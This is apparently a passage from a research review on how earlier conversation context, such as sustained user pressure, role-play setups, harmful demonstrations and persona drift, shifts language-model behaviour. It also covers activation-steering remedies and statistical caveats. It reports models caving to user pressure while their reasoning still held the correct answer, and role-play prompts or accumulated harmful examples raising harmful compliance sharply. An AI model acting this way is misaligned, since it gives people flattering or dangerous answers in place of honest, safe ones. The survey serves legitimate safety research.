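The risk mostly fell after turn 10, although the last few figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro come from 15 conversations or fewer. This fall doesn't show that the models became more resistant, because the questions on which a model gives way easily drop out first. The pressure on each remaining question could still be building up, but these totals can't show whether it is.

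Tang and colleagues also checked whether the models had lost track of the right answer. Where they could read a model's reasoning at the moment of collapse, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and type of question, so in those cases the models apparently gave in without being persuaded.

Emotional appeals preceded a weaker answer 44% of the time, compared with 22% for plain disagreement. But the simulated user chose its tactic after reading the conversation, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model's answers were already weakening. Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, though a human reviewer agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

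### Why a decline over turns is not a priming effect

The user's message changes from turn to turn in these conversations, unlike the target in a priming experiment, so a change in the model's answer could come from the new message, the history or both. Asking the original question again at each depth, in a separate copy of the conversation, would hold the target constant.

Selection also biases the evidence. Conversations leave the SPINE sample as soon as the model collapses, so the longer ones are those in which it had not yet collapsed. Public reports of chatbot harm have the opposite bias, because long conversations that ended safely rarely attract attention. Neither kind of sample shows how a given history would affect an average conversation.

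The model's replies also affect what the user writes next. When Tang and colleagues replaced their adaptive user with fixed scripts, DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate at turn 5 fell from 50% to 20%. An adaptive user limited to four strategies produced a 33% collapse rate, so some of that gap came from the wider choice of tactics. To isolate the effect of feedback, an experimenter could replay the user's messages from one adaptive conversation to a fresh copy of the model, so that they no longer respond to what the model has just written.

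Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. Two copies of one model settled into a style typical of that model, whatever the topic, while different models influenced each other's style unequally. Salmani and Lewis's shadow user was simulated by the same model as their assistant, so the two could have settled into such a style together, although debates may be a poor guide to conversations about harmful requests.

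Length alone does not seem to be the main cause of such declines. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions after 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 earlier turns. The earlier turns were procedural remarks, related discussion, vague references to invented things, or attempts to push the model towards the wrong answer. More turns usually left accuracy unchanged or improved it. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy fell as misleading turns accumulated. It also answered "I don't know" less often, so it gave wrong answers more confidently.

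*DelusionEval* (2026) varies how many earlier messages a chatbot can see, then uses a regression to separate the effect of the amount of context from the effect of how often the chatbot has already shown the behaviour being measured. This is a useful control, but other differences between conversations where the behaviour was common and those where it was rare could still affect the results.

### What remains when the pressure stops

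To test whether an effect fades, an experimenter has to remove its cause. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a user insist with growing force on one wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask the model to ignore that pressure and answer factually. The study covered seven open models and 500 questions from each of two tests. The outcome was the probability of that wrong answer minus its probability in a fresh conversation.

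After the request to ignore the pressure, that probability was still 0.303 higher on average. A neutral history produced a difference of −0.007, so the length of the dialogue does not explain the result. The effect varied widely between models and tests. For Qwen2.5-7B on one test, the probability rose from 0.10 to 0.93 under pressure and returned to 0.11 after the request. For Mistral-7B on the other test, it rose from 0.09 to 0.92 and fell only to 0.75.

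Shnaidman then removed the user's pressure in stages, using five combinations of model and test with large remaining effects.

| Pressure left in the context | Increase in probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.462 |
| All but the strongest turn | 0.408 |
| Only the mildest pressure | 0.278 |
| None | 0.001 |

The mildest pressure alone produced 60% of the full effect, which suggests that the first turn of pressure matters most. But the turns differed in strength and position as well as number, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of adding more turns. The history also included the model's own replies, which may have endorsed the wrong answer, so Shnaidman could not separate a tendency to follow the user from a tendency to stay consistent with earlier replies. Li and colleagues' method of replacing those replies with neutral text could separate the two.

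*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying dose and lag deliberately. A simulated user revealed information at four levels, from public facts to emotional vulnerability. Four models answered messages at the same level of disclosure after different conversation histories. The study measured 26 aspects of how the models treated the user, such as whether they accepted the user's account of events.

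Changing only the deepest level of the user's disclosures produced a significant difference in 1.6% of comparisons, and changing only the order did so in 0.7%. When the disclosures were both deeper and more prolonged, 20.4% of comparisons showed a significant difference. Kwok and colleagues attribute this higher rate to accumulated exposure. However, changing the average depth while holding the deepest point and its position fixed made a difference in only 0.8% of comparisons. They acknowledge that they have not separated the effects of depth, duration and recency.

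To study fading, the researchers had the user open up and then return to public facts for four turns. Of the 38 effects present when the user had opened up most, 30 were still detectable after those four turns, at a median of 58% of their original size. If the decline continued at that rate, the effects would halve about every five turns, but two measurements cannot show whether it would continue or level off. Some of the drop is probably a statistical artefact, because the 38 effects were selected for being large enough to be significant at first, and effects selected that way tend to look smaller when measured again.

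A lasting effect may also be reasonable. In one conversation, the user mentioned panic attacks. Four turns later, when the user was looking for a project document, GPT-5.6 Sol still included advice about panic attacks, as a thoughtful person might.

The type of content also affects how long its influence lasts. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) inserted content into the context once and then added unrelated turns, so the amount of inserted content stayed fixed while the distance from it grew. Wang tested Llama-3.1-8B with ten runs per condition.

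| Inserted content | Influenced the answer at once | After 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | 0% | 0% |
| Preference, such as always recommending Python | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction | 100% | 100% |
| Sign-off in the style of a persona | 90% | 10% |

With ten runs, a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. An instruction that applies to every answer is supposed to last, so the second and third rows may just show the model following instructions. The fading sign-off looks more like a priming effect, but it has little to do with safety. False facts did not always fail, since two Qwen models kept repeating them in a longer test.

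### Persona drift in coding sessions

Persona drift usually means a gradual shift away from the model's default assistant character. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in real coding sessions, mainly one with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. The researchers copied the context at 12 positions, asked an unrelated question in each copy, then discarded the copy. This let them use the same questions as targets throughout the session without affecting it.

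One question was about the model's favourite programming language. The model chose Python after the coding session, but answered that it had no preferences after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. The drift score is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

The drift score was at least 0.30 in 17 of 23 models. Among the 22 models tested at every position, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. Across 57 sessions, drift was already present a tenth of the way through and declined slightly afterwards, so the change was closer to a single early shift than the name "drift" suggests. Most tests used a fixed window of text, so later snapshots did not necessarily contain more text that could shift the model's behaviour, but the pattern was the same with untruncated contexts.

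Coding tools often compact a long context by replacing older material with a summary. Across 169 compactions, the average drift score changed by only −0.03. Summaries may preserve whatever causes the shift, or the coding work that follows may quickly restore the shift.

Real coding material in general seems to be enough to change the answers. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions changed them by a similar amount, so the history of any one session does not seem to be the cause. In the main comparison, all 23 models also read a transcript that Claude had produced, though other developers made most of those models.

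The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. The main judge gave an average drift score of 0.165 across the 57 sessions, but the averages from five judges differed even in direction. Differences between models were more stable. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 scored 1.20 and GPT-6 scored close to zero. Stating a favourite language is harmless, and the study did not test whether the same models became more willing to help with dangerous requests. It also measured only their answers, so it does not show whether the shift matches the drift that other researchers have seen in internal activations.

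### Reminders

Ding and colleagues almost completely reversed the shift with one reminder of about 78 tokens. They told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a one-line command. Scores rose close to the maximum for nearly all models and did not detectably decline over the periods tested.

This is weaker evidence of recovery than it appears. The reminder contained instructions for answering questions about the model's preferences, so a high score may only show that the model followed them. Models that had hardly drifted also scored near the maximum. On other tests of output format, a reminder with the same structure that didn't mention the model's character worked just as well. Ding and colleagues accept that their reminder is a general reset rather than a specific remedy for drift.

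*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models played students with ADHD, so drift here meant moving away from an assigned character rather than from the default assistant. Every four turns, judges rated 18 symptoms in the student's messages.

| Text added during the conversation | Reduction in drift |
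|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder of the persona | 22–27% |
| Full persona description | 35–38% |
| Instruction written to correct specific behaviours | 87% |

Sending a reminder only when the ratings had slipped was no better than sending it on a fixed schedule. The reminder's content mattered more than its timing. But the model that wrote the specific instructions was given the target and current rating for each symptom, and the researchers used the same ratings to measure success. Some of the 87% may come from tailoring the instructions to those ratings. An independent measure of the student's character would show whether the improvement was broader.

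### Separating dose from lag

*Automatic or Controlled?* shows how to vary dose and lag independently by repeating words. Fifteen models classified nouns as living or non-living. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other nouns between appearances. The paper measured the change in the log-odds of the correct answer since the noun's first appearance.

By the fourth appearance, all seven base models had gained between 5.0 and 6.9, regardless of the distance between appearances. In five of the eight instruction-tuned models, the gain shrank reliably as the distance grew. In one of them, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, repetition eventually worsened performance. A safety effect could likewise last longer in a base model than in the chat model built from it, so results from one may not apply to the other.

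A safety version could put twelve exchanges before the invented conveyor-belt request. One, two or four of these would be primes, and the rest would be neutral. The table gives their order.

| Number of primes | No neutral exchanges before the target | 4 neutral exchanges before the target | 8 neutral exchanges before the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 neutral, 1 prime | 7 neutral, 1 prime, 4 neutral | 3 neutral, 1 prime, 8 neutral |
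| 2 | 10 neutral, 2 primes | 6 neutral, 2 primes, 4 neutral | 2 neutral, 2 primes, 8 neutral |
| 4 | 8 neutral, 4 primes | 4 neutral, 4 primes, 4 neutral | 4 primes, 8 neutral |

Each of the nine arrangements would run once with primes that skip checks and once with matched primes that respect them. With a baseline conversation of twelve neutral exchanges, that makes 19 conversations per target, or 3,800 for 200 targets. The difference between the matched versions should grow down each column if the primes' effects add up, and shrink along each row if they fade. The full grid would also show whether the effect of four primes fades more slowly than the effect of one.

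The experimenter should write the assistant's side of the neutral exchanges too, because a prime could persist through replies the model writes itself. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that the quality of an agent's first four steps in a maze affected the next sixty, even when those early steps soon dropped out of its context. The agent's own later moves must have carried the influence forward. Running a second version in which the model writes its own replies would show how much of the priming effect persists through them.

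Two other explanations need controls. The first is position. With the total fixed at twelve exchanges, a prime further from the target is also nearer the start of the conversation, where text may have a special influence. Repeating some arrangements with extra neutral exchanges at the beginning would separate the effect of position from that of distance. The second is the choice of neutral material. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that behaviour carries over from earlier turns most strongly for refusals, and that the carry-over disappears when the conversation is incoherent. A sudden change of subject could therefore remove an effect that would have survived the same distance in a connected conversation, so the experiment needs both filler that stays on the subject and filler that changes it.

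No study published by early December 2026 appears to have used this design to measure refusal or harmful compliance. Dai and Patel varied dose and lag separately, but used harmless demonstrations as filler instead of neutral text. Wang used unrelated turns as filler but tested only one dose. Kwok and colleagues varied exposure and delay, but their simulated user generated new messages in response to each conversation, so the turns between the deep disclosures and the final measurement were not fixed.

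## What happens inside the model

A change in a model's answers shows that earlier text had an effect, but several processes could produce the same change. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can examine what the model computes between the prime and the answer, then alter that computation and see whether the effect disappears.

### Directions and ablation

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama-2-13B, for example, has 40 layers and uses 5,120 numbers per token. Each list defines a point in activation space, which has one dimension for each number. A direction in this space is a way of moving from one point to another.

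In a toy model with only two activations per token, the activations at the answer token might be (5, 2) for "Yes" and (1, 2) for "No". The difference is (4, 0), so the direction that separates the two answers lies along the first axis.

To ablate a direction, a researcher sets the activations' position along it to a fixed value, usually an average. In this example, setting the first number to 3 and leaving the second unchanged gives (3, 2) after either answer, so the activations no longer reveal which answer the model gave. In a real model, the activations after the two answers differ in many other ways too, so ablating one direction may leave most of an effect in place. The smaller the share that remains, the more the effect depended on that direction.

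### One changed token

Armstrong used this method to study how a planted "Yes" or "No" to one question affects a model's answer to another question on the same topic. Each of the 120 topics has six questions. For chess, they include whether it is an art form and whether it is dangerous. Each topic therefore has 30 ordered pairs of questions, for a total of 3,600.

Because the two versions of a conversation differ in exactly one token, any difference in the model's computation must start there. The effect on the second answer, which Armstrong calls coupling, is

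coupling = log-odds of a second "Yes" after "Yes" − log-odds of a second "Yes" after "No"

A negative value means that a first "Yes" makes a second one less likely.

None of these are safety questions, and the models had no reason to refuse them. The study covers 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. In 21 of them, the first answer changed the probability of a second "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the other, Qwen3-0.6B, the change was 71 points.

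In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, most pairs had negative coupling, so the models were not simply repeating themselves. Some of this negative coupling is sensible, since a person who calls a tomato a fruit is less likely to also call it a vegetable. Coupling therefore reflects both priming and reasonable inference.

For each question, Armstrong subtracted the activations after "No" from those after "Yes" to get a "commitment direction". When two questions had similar directions, answering one tended to shift the answer to the other the same way, an effect called coupling. The rank correlation between similarity and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the 22 models, measured on topics not used to choose the layer. It was still 0.27 to 0.68 after controlling for similarities in the questions' text and in the model's activations before it answered.

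Armstrong then averaged the directions into one for each model and ablated it across a range of layers. This left at most 15% of the coupling in any model, and at most 17% when Armstrong grouped the pairs by how confident the model was. Ablating a random direction instead left at least 75% of the coupling in every instruction-tuned model. One direction, shared by questions about food, animals and politicians, therefore accounts for most of the effect.

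That direction does more than record an earlier answer. Ablating it at every token multiplied Gemma-2-27B's perplexity by 15, but ablating it at every token except the first raised perplexity by only 10%. Even then, two Qwen3 models changed at least a third of their answers to questions asked in isolation. The direction seems to carry part of a general tendency to answer yes or no, so ablating it may remove some of that tendency as well as the earlier answer's influence.

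### The same signal with opposite effects

Armstrong also pushed the activations a fixed distance along the shared direction and recorded how the second answer changed. In the three base models, the push towards "Yes" made "Yes" less likely for 0% to 21% of questions. In their instruction-tuned versions, it did so for 14% to 49% of questions, and in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on one of the same base models, for 96%.

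How a question responded to this push predicted its coupling well in most models, but the strength of the signal left by the first answer did not. A priming experiment on safety might likewise depend more on the choice of targets than of primes.

The system prompt mattered too. Armstrong's main test used a prompt to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a survey. Armstrong repeated the test on six models with an ordinary assistant prompt, and with survey statements that the model marked true or false. The table shows the share of pairs with positive coupling.

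| Model | Survey, yes or no | Survey, true or false | Assistant, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 18% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 46% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 26% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 35% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 47% | 47% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 33% | 46% |

In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing only the system prompt reversed the usual sign of the effect. The questions were the same, so the logical relations between them can't explain the reversal. Armstrong traced it to attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The ten heads that mattered most under the survey prompt pushed the answer the opposite way under the assistant prompt. In the other five models, the corresponding heads pushed the same way under both prompts.

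This result comes from one small model answering in single words. But if refusals work similarly, a prime that makes a model more cautious under one developer's system prompt could make it less cautious under another's.

### The Assistant Axis

Persona drift may also correspond to a direction in the model's activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for one in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, using five system prompts per role and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. They discarded replies that did not express the role, then averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get one point per role.

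The roles varied most along a line from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The models' default character was close to the evaluator end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activations minus the average over the roles.

They then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four kinds of subject. The models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user discussed emotional problems as if in therapy or pressed them about AI consciousness. This happened in all three models and with three different models playing the user.

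The coding result does not necessarily conflict with the drift Ding and colleagues found, since their sessions were far longer and they did not measure activations.

It is unclear whether the movement along the axis built up over time. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message. But each message also reflects the conversation before it, and they did not ask the same question at different points in a conversation, so earlier turns could still have a separate effect.

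Another of their experiments is closer to a priming design. In the first turn, the model played one of 275 roles and answered a harmless question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Position on the axis accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The kind of character also mattered, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both were about equally far from the assistant. The role instruction was still in the context when the harmful question arrived, so some of the effect may come from the model obeying it.

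### Steering back towards the assistant

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues paired harmful questions with role-play prompts designed to get them answered, in 1,100 combinations. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time with the role-play prompts, and 0.5% to 4.5% without them. Pushing the models towards the assistant end of the axis significantly reduced the harmful answers. The models usually still replied, but addressed a harmless version of the subject.

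A constant push affects every reply, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried activation capping, which acts only when the activations fall below a threshold τ on the axis. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, then

*h* becomes *h* + (τ − *h*·*v*)*v* whenever *h*·*v* < τ

where *h*·*v* is the position of *h* along the axis. This moves the activations back to the threshold and leaves everything else about them unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

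A model that gave harmful answers 80% of the time would still give them about 32% of the time after a cut of about 60%. Lu and colleagues chose the threshold and layers based on results from these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts. Their tests of the model's abilities did not measure how often it refused harmless requests. Such refusals rose sharply when Chowdhury and colleagues edited activations to counteract role-play.

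In one conversation, ordinary requests had an effect similar to steering. Qwen was playing an information broker and had consistently given unethical advice. After several how-to questions, its activations returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. This is a single case, but it fits the finding that the latest message matters most.

### Context as evidence

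These studies show where an effect travels inside a model, but not why context produces it. One possible explanation is that the model uses context as evidence about what kind of text it is processing. It can predict the next word on a web page better if it identifies the page as a recipe, a legal notice or an angry letter. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) showed mathematically that learning from examples in a prompt can arise this way. The model infers a hidden concept that the examples share and uses it to make predictions.

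Applied to safety, the hidden concept could be a character. Let *c* be a careless assistant and *d* the default one. Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of *c* after a reply = log-odds before + log [P(reply | *c*) / P(reply | *d*)]

Suppose the log-odds that the model is playing a careless assistant rather than the default one start at −4, a probability of about 2%. A reply that the careless assistant would give 50% of the time and the default assistant 5% adds log(10), or 2.3, which raises the probability to 15%. A second such reply raises it to 65%. A reply that both would give equally often leaves the probability unchanged, however unusual the reply is.

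Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which discounts later demonstrations, treats steering as a change to the starting log-odds. In the earlier example with starting log-odds of −4, the persona became as likely as not after 16 demonstrations. Steering that lowered the starting log-odds by 2 would move this crossover point to 36 demonstrations, and steering that raised them by 2 would move it to 4. In their experiments, which used a separate direction for each persona, predicted and actual crossover points correlated at 0.97. If the Assistant Axis works the same way, steering along it would delay the effect of harmful demonstrations but not prevent it.

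Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, trained models to suppress a behaviour, then used demonstrations to bring it back. A formula based on Bayesian inference accurately predicted when the behaviour would return. This would be expected if training had made the behaviour less likely before any demonstrations, without removing the ability.

A good fit does not prove that a model performs Bayesian inference, because Arora and colleagues' formula was about as accurate as existing formulas not based on that assumption. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) also describes earlier work that separates recognising a familiar task from learning a new one. The evidence account most naturally describes recognition, but Bigelow and colleagues' formula also fitted a task with scrambled labels, where the model had to learn a new rule.

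### Context as error-driven learning

In a second account, the model behaves as if it were learning from its prediction errors. Training works this way, since each example changes the weights more if the model predicted it badly. The weights stay fixed while the model reads a prompt, but its activations might change in a similar way. In a simple version of this account, a reply that the model assigned probability *p* shifts its later behaviour towards similar replies by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*.

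This is close to the implicit learning account of priming in people, and both predict the inverse frequency effect. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, tested that prediction with sentences from the Prime-LM corpus.

Their test relies on differences in how likely verbs are to take each dative form. For each of 22 verbs, they measured the share of probability a model assigned to the prepositional form without a prime. They then paired primes containing each verb with targets that shared no words with the primes, making 92,400 pairs in all.

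If a verb prefers the prepositional form, a double-object prime with that verb is surprising and should push the target strongly towards the double object. A prepositional prime with the same verb is expected and should push only weakly towards the prepositional form. A plot of the probability of a prepositional target against the prime verb's preference for the prepositional form should therefore slope downwards for both kinds of prime.

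As a check, Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2 on one prime at a time, a process that is error-driven by design. Both lines sloped downwards, but only the line for double-object primes sloped clearly. They then put the prime before the target without changing the weights. The table gives the slopes, with 95% intervals, for sentences whose recipient was a pronoun, as in "bought him a coffee".

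| Model | After a prepositional prime | After a double-object prime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.011 (−0.043 to 0.065) | −0.037 (−0.090 to 0.015) |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.020 (−0.067 to 0.026) | −0.086 (−0.126 to −0.045) |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.059 (−0.113 to −0.005) | −0.099 (−0.134 to −0.063) |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | −0.078 (−0.121 to −0.035) | −0.078 (−0.114 to −0.043) |

GPT-2 showed no clear effect, Llama 2 7B showed an effect for one kind of prime, and the two largest models showed it for both kinds. The effect is modest. With a slope of −0.08, a verb whose preference for the prepositional form is 50 points stronger than another's lowers the target's prepositional share by 4 points.

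When the recipient was a noun, as in "bought a guy a coffee", every interval included zero. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models learn better from sentences with pronouns because they have seen more of them. They also conclude that the effect grows with model size, but the models come from three families with different training data, so size may not be the only cause.

Their argument assumes that only error-driven learning can produce an inverse frequency effect. But a Bayesian learner can produce one too. Consider a learner that estimates how common a structure is by counting. If it has seen *n* sentences and a share *p* had the structure, then one more such sentence raises its estimate by

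(*np* + 1)/(*n* + 1) − *p* = (1 − *p*)/(*n* + 1)

The change is proportional to 1 − *p*, as in the error-driven account. With nine earlier sentences, the estimate rises by 9 percentage points if *p* was 10% and by 1 percentage point if it was 90%. The inverse frequency effect is therefore evidence against the model simply repeating the prime regardless of how surprising it is, but it is not evidence for error-driven learning over Bayesian inference.

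In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) looked for the error signal itself. They extracted activations from Llama models that had just read several primes, then added them to the activations for a target with no prime. From the middle layers onwards, this was enough to produce structural priming. The extracted activations encoded how surprising each prime had been, but the part that encoded surprise did not cause the priming. The stronger effect of surprising primes must therefore depend on something this method does not transfer. The study also shows that finding information in a model's activations does not establish that the model uses it.

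### What each account predicts for safety

On both accounts, a rare harmful example should move a well-trained model more than a common benign one. Suppose the model would give the harmful reply in a demonstration 1% of the time and the helpful reply in a benign one 95% of the time. The prediction errors are 0.99 and 0.05, so the harmful example should have about 20 times the effect. On the evidence account, if a careless assistant would give the harmful reply 50% of the time, the harmful example adds log(50), or 3.9, to the log-odds. If both characters are equally likely to give the benign reply, the benign example adds nothing.

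Harmful demonstrations had a greater effect in most of Dai and Patel's models, which fits this shared prediction, but a model that simply copied the most similar earlier exchange would show the same pattern.

The two accounts can differ on the effect of further safety training. If training reduces the default assistant's rate of harmful replies from 1% to 0.1%, the prediction error hardly changes, from 0.99 to 0.999. The evidence from one harmful example rises from 3.9 to 6.2, so each example should have a stronger effect, even though the model is safer when its context contains no such examples. But training might instead lower the initial probability of the careless character, which would leave the strength of each example unchanged. Comparing models before and after training would distinguish the accounts only if researchers could separate these two changes.

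Some existing findings fit one account better than the other:

| Finding | Fits more easily | Why it does not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful demonstrations had more effect when they came last (Dai and Patel) | Error-driven learning, in which later updates can partly undo earlier ones | Evidence could also count for less as it gets older |
| The same harmful answers changed Gemini as demonstrations but not as documents (Liu and colleagues) | Evidence, since a document says little about the assistant's character | The demonstrations also invited the model to continue the pattern |
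| Benign demonstrations roughly halved the odds of harmful compliance in two models (Dai and Patel) | Evidence, if a safe assistant is slightly more likely to give such replies | Many small error-driven updates could add up to the same effect |
| Behaviour changes slowly, then quickly, then levels off (Bigelow and colleagues) | Neither | Simple versions of both accounts predict an S-shaped curve |

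A better test would vary how surprising a harmful demonstration is while keeping its value as evidence constant. An experimenter could measure how often a model complies with each request by default, and again with a system prompt that describes a careless character. In this invented example, the careless character is twice as likely as the default assistant to comply with either request:

| Demonstrated request | Default assistant complies | Careless character complies | Evidence, log(ratio) | Prediction error, 1 − *p* |
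|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 90% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| B | 5% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.95 |

Demonstrations of A and B should raise harmful compliance equally on the evidence account, whereas B should have nearly twice the effect of A on the error-driven account. The experiment would need many requests of each kind on similar subjects, and a model's inference might involve characters other than these two. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested for an inverse frequency effect in refusals or harmful compliance.

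## How large the effects are and what can distort them

Studies of earlier context report their results as percentage points, shares of variance or correlations, so the results are hard to compare. When a study gives two rates, they can be converted to a log odds ratio, the scale used for priming in people. A value of 0.7 means the odds doubled, 2.3 means they rose tenfold and 4.6 means they rose a hundredfold. The table gives the main results on this scale, each for either one named model or an average across models.

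| Study | What differs | Outcome | Rates | Log odds ratio | Priming controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahowald and colleagues, people | Sentence structure, no shared words | Same structure | 50% to 63%, for a 50% starting rate | 0.5 | Near-identical meaning |
| Meincke and colleagues, three models | No persuasion or persuasion | Compliance | 35% to 51% | 0.7 | A comparison prompt for each technique |
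| Pucci and colleagues, seven base models | Double-object or prepositional prime | Prepositional share of datives | 69% to 86% | 1.1 | Opposite primes, two baselines, unrelated targets |
| Parikh, 106 models | "Right?" or "maybe?" | Agreement | 41% to 68% | 1.1 | One-word difference, neutral question |
| Dai and Patel, Llama-3.1-8B | 16 or 48 harmful demonstrations out of 64 | Harmful compliance | 23% to 51% | 1.2 | Fixed total, separate sets of requests |
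| Jordan, Claude Opus 5 | No earlier turn or a refused larger request | Gives a loaded opinion | 29% to 66% | 1.5 | Fixed target, two baselines |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, three models | No role-play or all three parts | Harmful compliance | 14% to 80% | 3.2 | Fixed request, every combination of parts |
| Deng and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol | Danger present or removed | Supports going ahead | 17% to 85% | 3.3 | One edited message, fixed target |
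| *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Gemma-4-26B, medical request | First or fifty-first reply | Unsafe reply | 15% to 85% | 3.5 | None, since the user's message changes |
| Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | Documents or demonstrations | Misaligned reply | 0.6% to 30.6% | 4.3 | Identical answers, ten sets of examples |
| Rodríguez Salgado, Sonnet 4.6 | Consistency sentence absent or present | Unsafe action | 0% to 98% | 9.0, with a correction | Fixed unsafe history, one-sentence difference |
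| Armstrong, 21 models | "No" or "Yes" as the earlier answer | Answers "Yes" | Average change of 6 to 22 points | No single value, since the direction varies | One-token difference |
| Wang and colleagues, three models | Story around the task | Mix of actions | Story explains 5 to 31 times as much variance as persona | Not computable from variance shares | Same stages and types of action |

None of the values above 3 measures the effect of earlier behaviour alone. The role-play prompts and the consistency sentence contain instructions, and Liu and colleagues' demonstrations set up a pattern for the model to continue. Deng and colleagues changed a fact that should change the answer. In the long conversations, both the user's messages and the history changed. The five model results between 0.7 and 1.5 are closer to the results for people, where the log odds ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.2 when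 the prime and target share words.

This is only a loose pattern, because the rows cover different models and tasks. Some results would also change a lot with another model or baseline. Jordan's result for Claude Opus 5 becomes 2.8 if the baseline is a harmless question instead of no earlier turn. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same refused request gives −1.0, meaning it made the model less likely to answer.

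The row for Chowdhury and colleagues uses their test of all eight combinations of parts, because their other comparison, between plain requests and role-play prompts, changed more than the role-play for some models. In that comparison, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of plain requests, depending on the model and test set, and 0% to 10.4% of role-play prompts. For the Llama and Qwen models, only the plain requests came with a system message saying that the model was a helpful assistant, so some of the drop could come from removing that message. Gemma does not accept system messages, so its two conditions did not differ in this way.

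### Floors and ceilings

Two effects can rank differently in percentage points than in log odds ratios. In *History Anchors*, adding the consistency sentence raised the rate of unsafe choices by 24 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 for GPT-4o mini, but the effect on the log-odds scale was larger for Gemini.

Gemini's value depends on an arbitrary correction. With the sentence included, it chose an unsafe action in all 100 scenarios, so the odds are 100 to 0 and their logarithm is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts:

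log(100.5/0.5) − log(76.5/24.5) = 5.30 − 1.14 = 4.16

Other small additions are just as easy to justify, and they give different answers.

| Model | Unsafe choices | Change in points | Adding 0.1 | Adding 0.5 | Adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% to 100% | 24 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% to 76% | 36 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The correction hardly changes the result for GPT-4o mini, because none of its counts is close to zero. For Gemini, which scored 100 out of 100, the true rate could be as low as about 97%, which would give a log odds ratio of 2.3. Gemini's effect is probably larger on this scale, but the data are not enough to tell by how much.

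If a model makes the same choice in every run, running more trials can make the estimated effect look larger. When Rodríguez Salgado reordered the answer options, Gemini chose an unsafe action in 142 of 300 runs without the sentence and in all 300 with it. With 0.5 added to each count, the log odds ratio is 6.5 instead of 4.2. About half of the increase comes from the lower baseline. The rest comes from the number of runs, because 300 out of 300 gives a larger corrected value than 100 out of 100.

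A rate of 0% or 100% can also come from very few replies. The shorter conversations in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* used ten trees for each model and request, and each tree starts with two replies, so the first-reply rates of 85%, 90% and 100% come from 20 replies each. Even if all 20 are safe, the true rate of unsafe replies could be up to about 14%.

Using token probabilities avoids infinite values, but it can exaggerate changes that no user would notice. When instruction-tuned models were asked the second question alone, they gave their answer a probability of at least 99% in two thirds of Armstrong's test pairs. A rise from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log odds but is less than one percentage point. A study should report both rates alongside any log odds ratio, so readers can see whether behaviour changed in practice.

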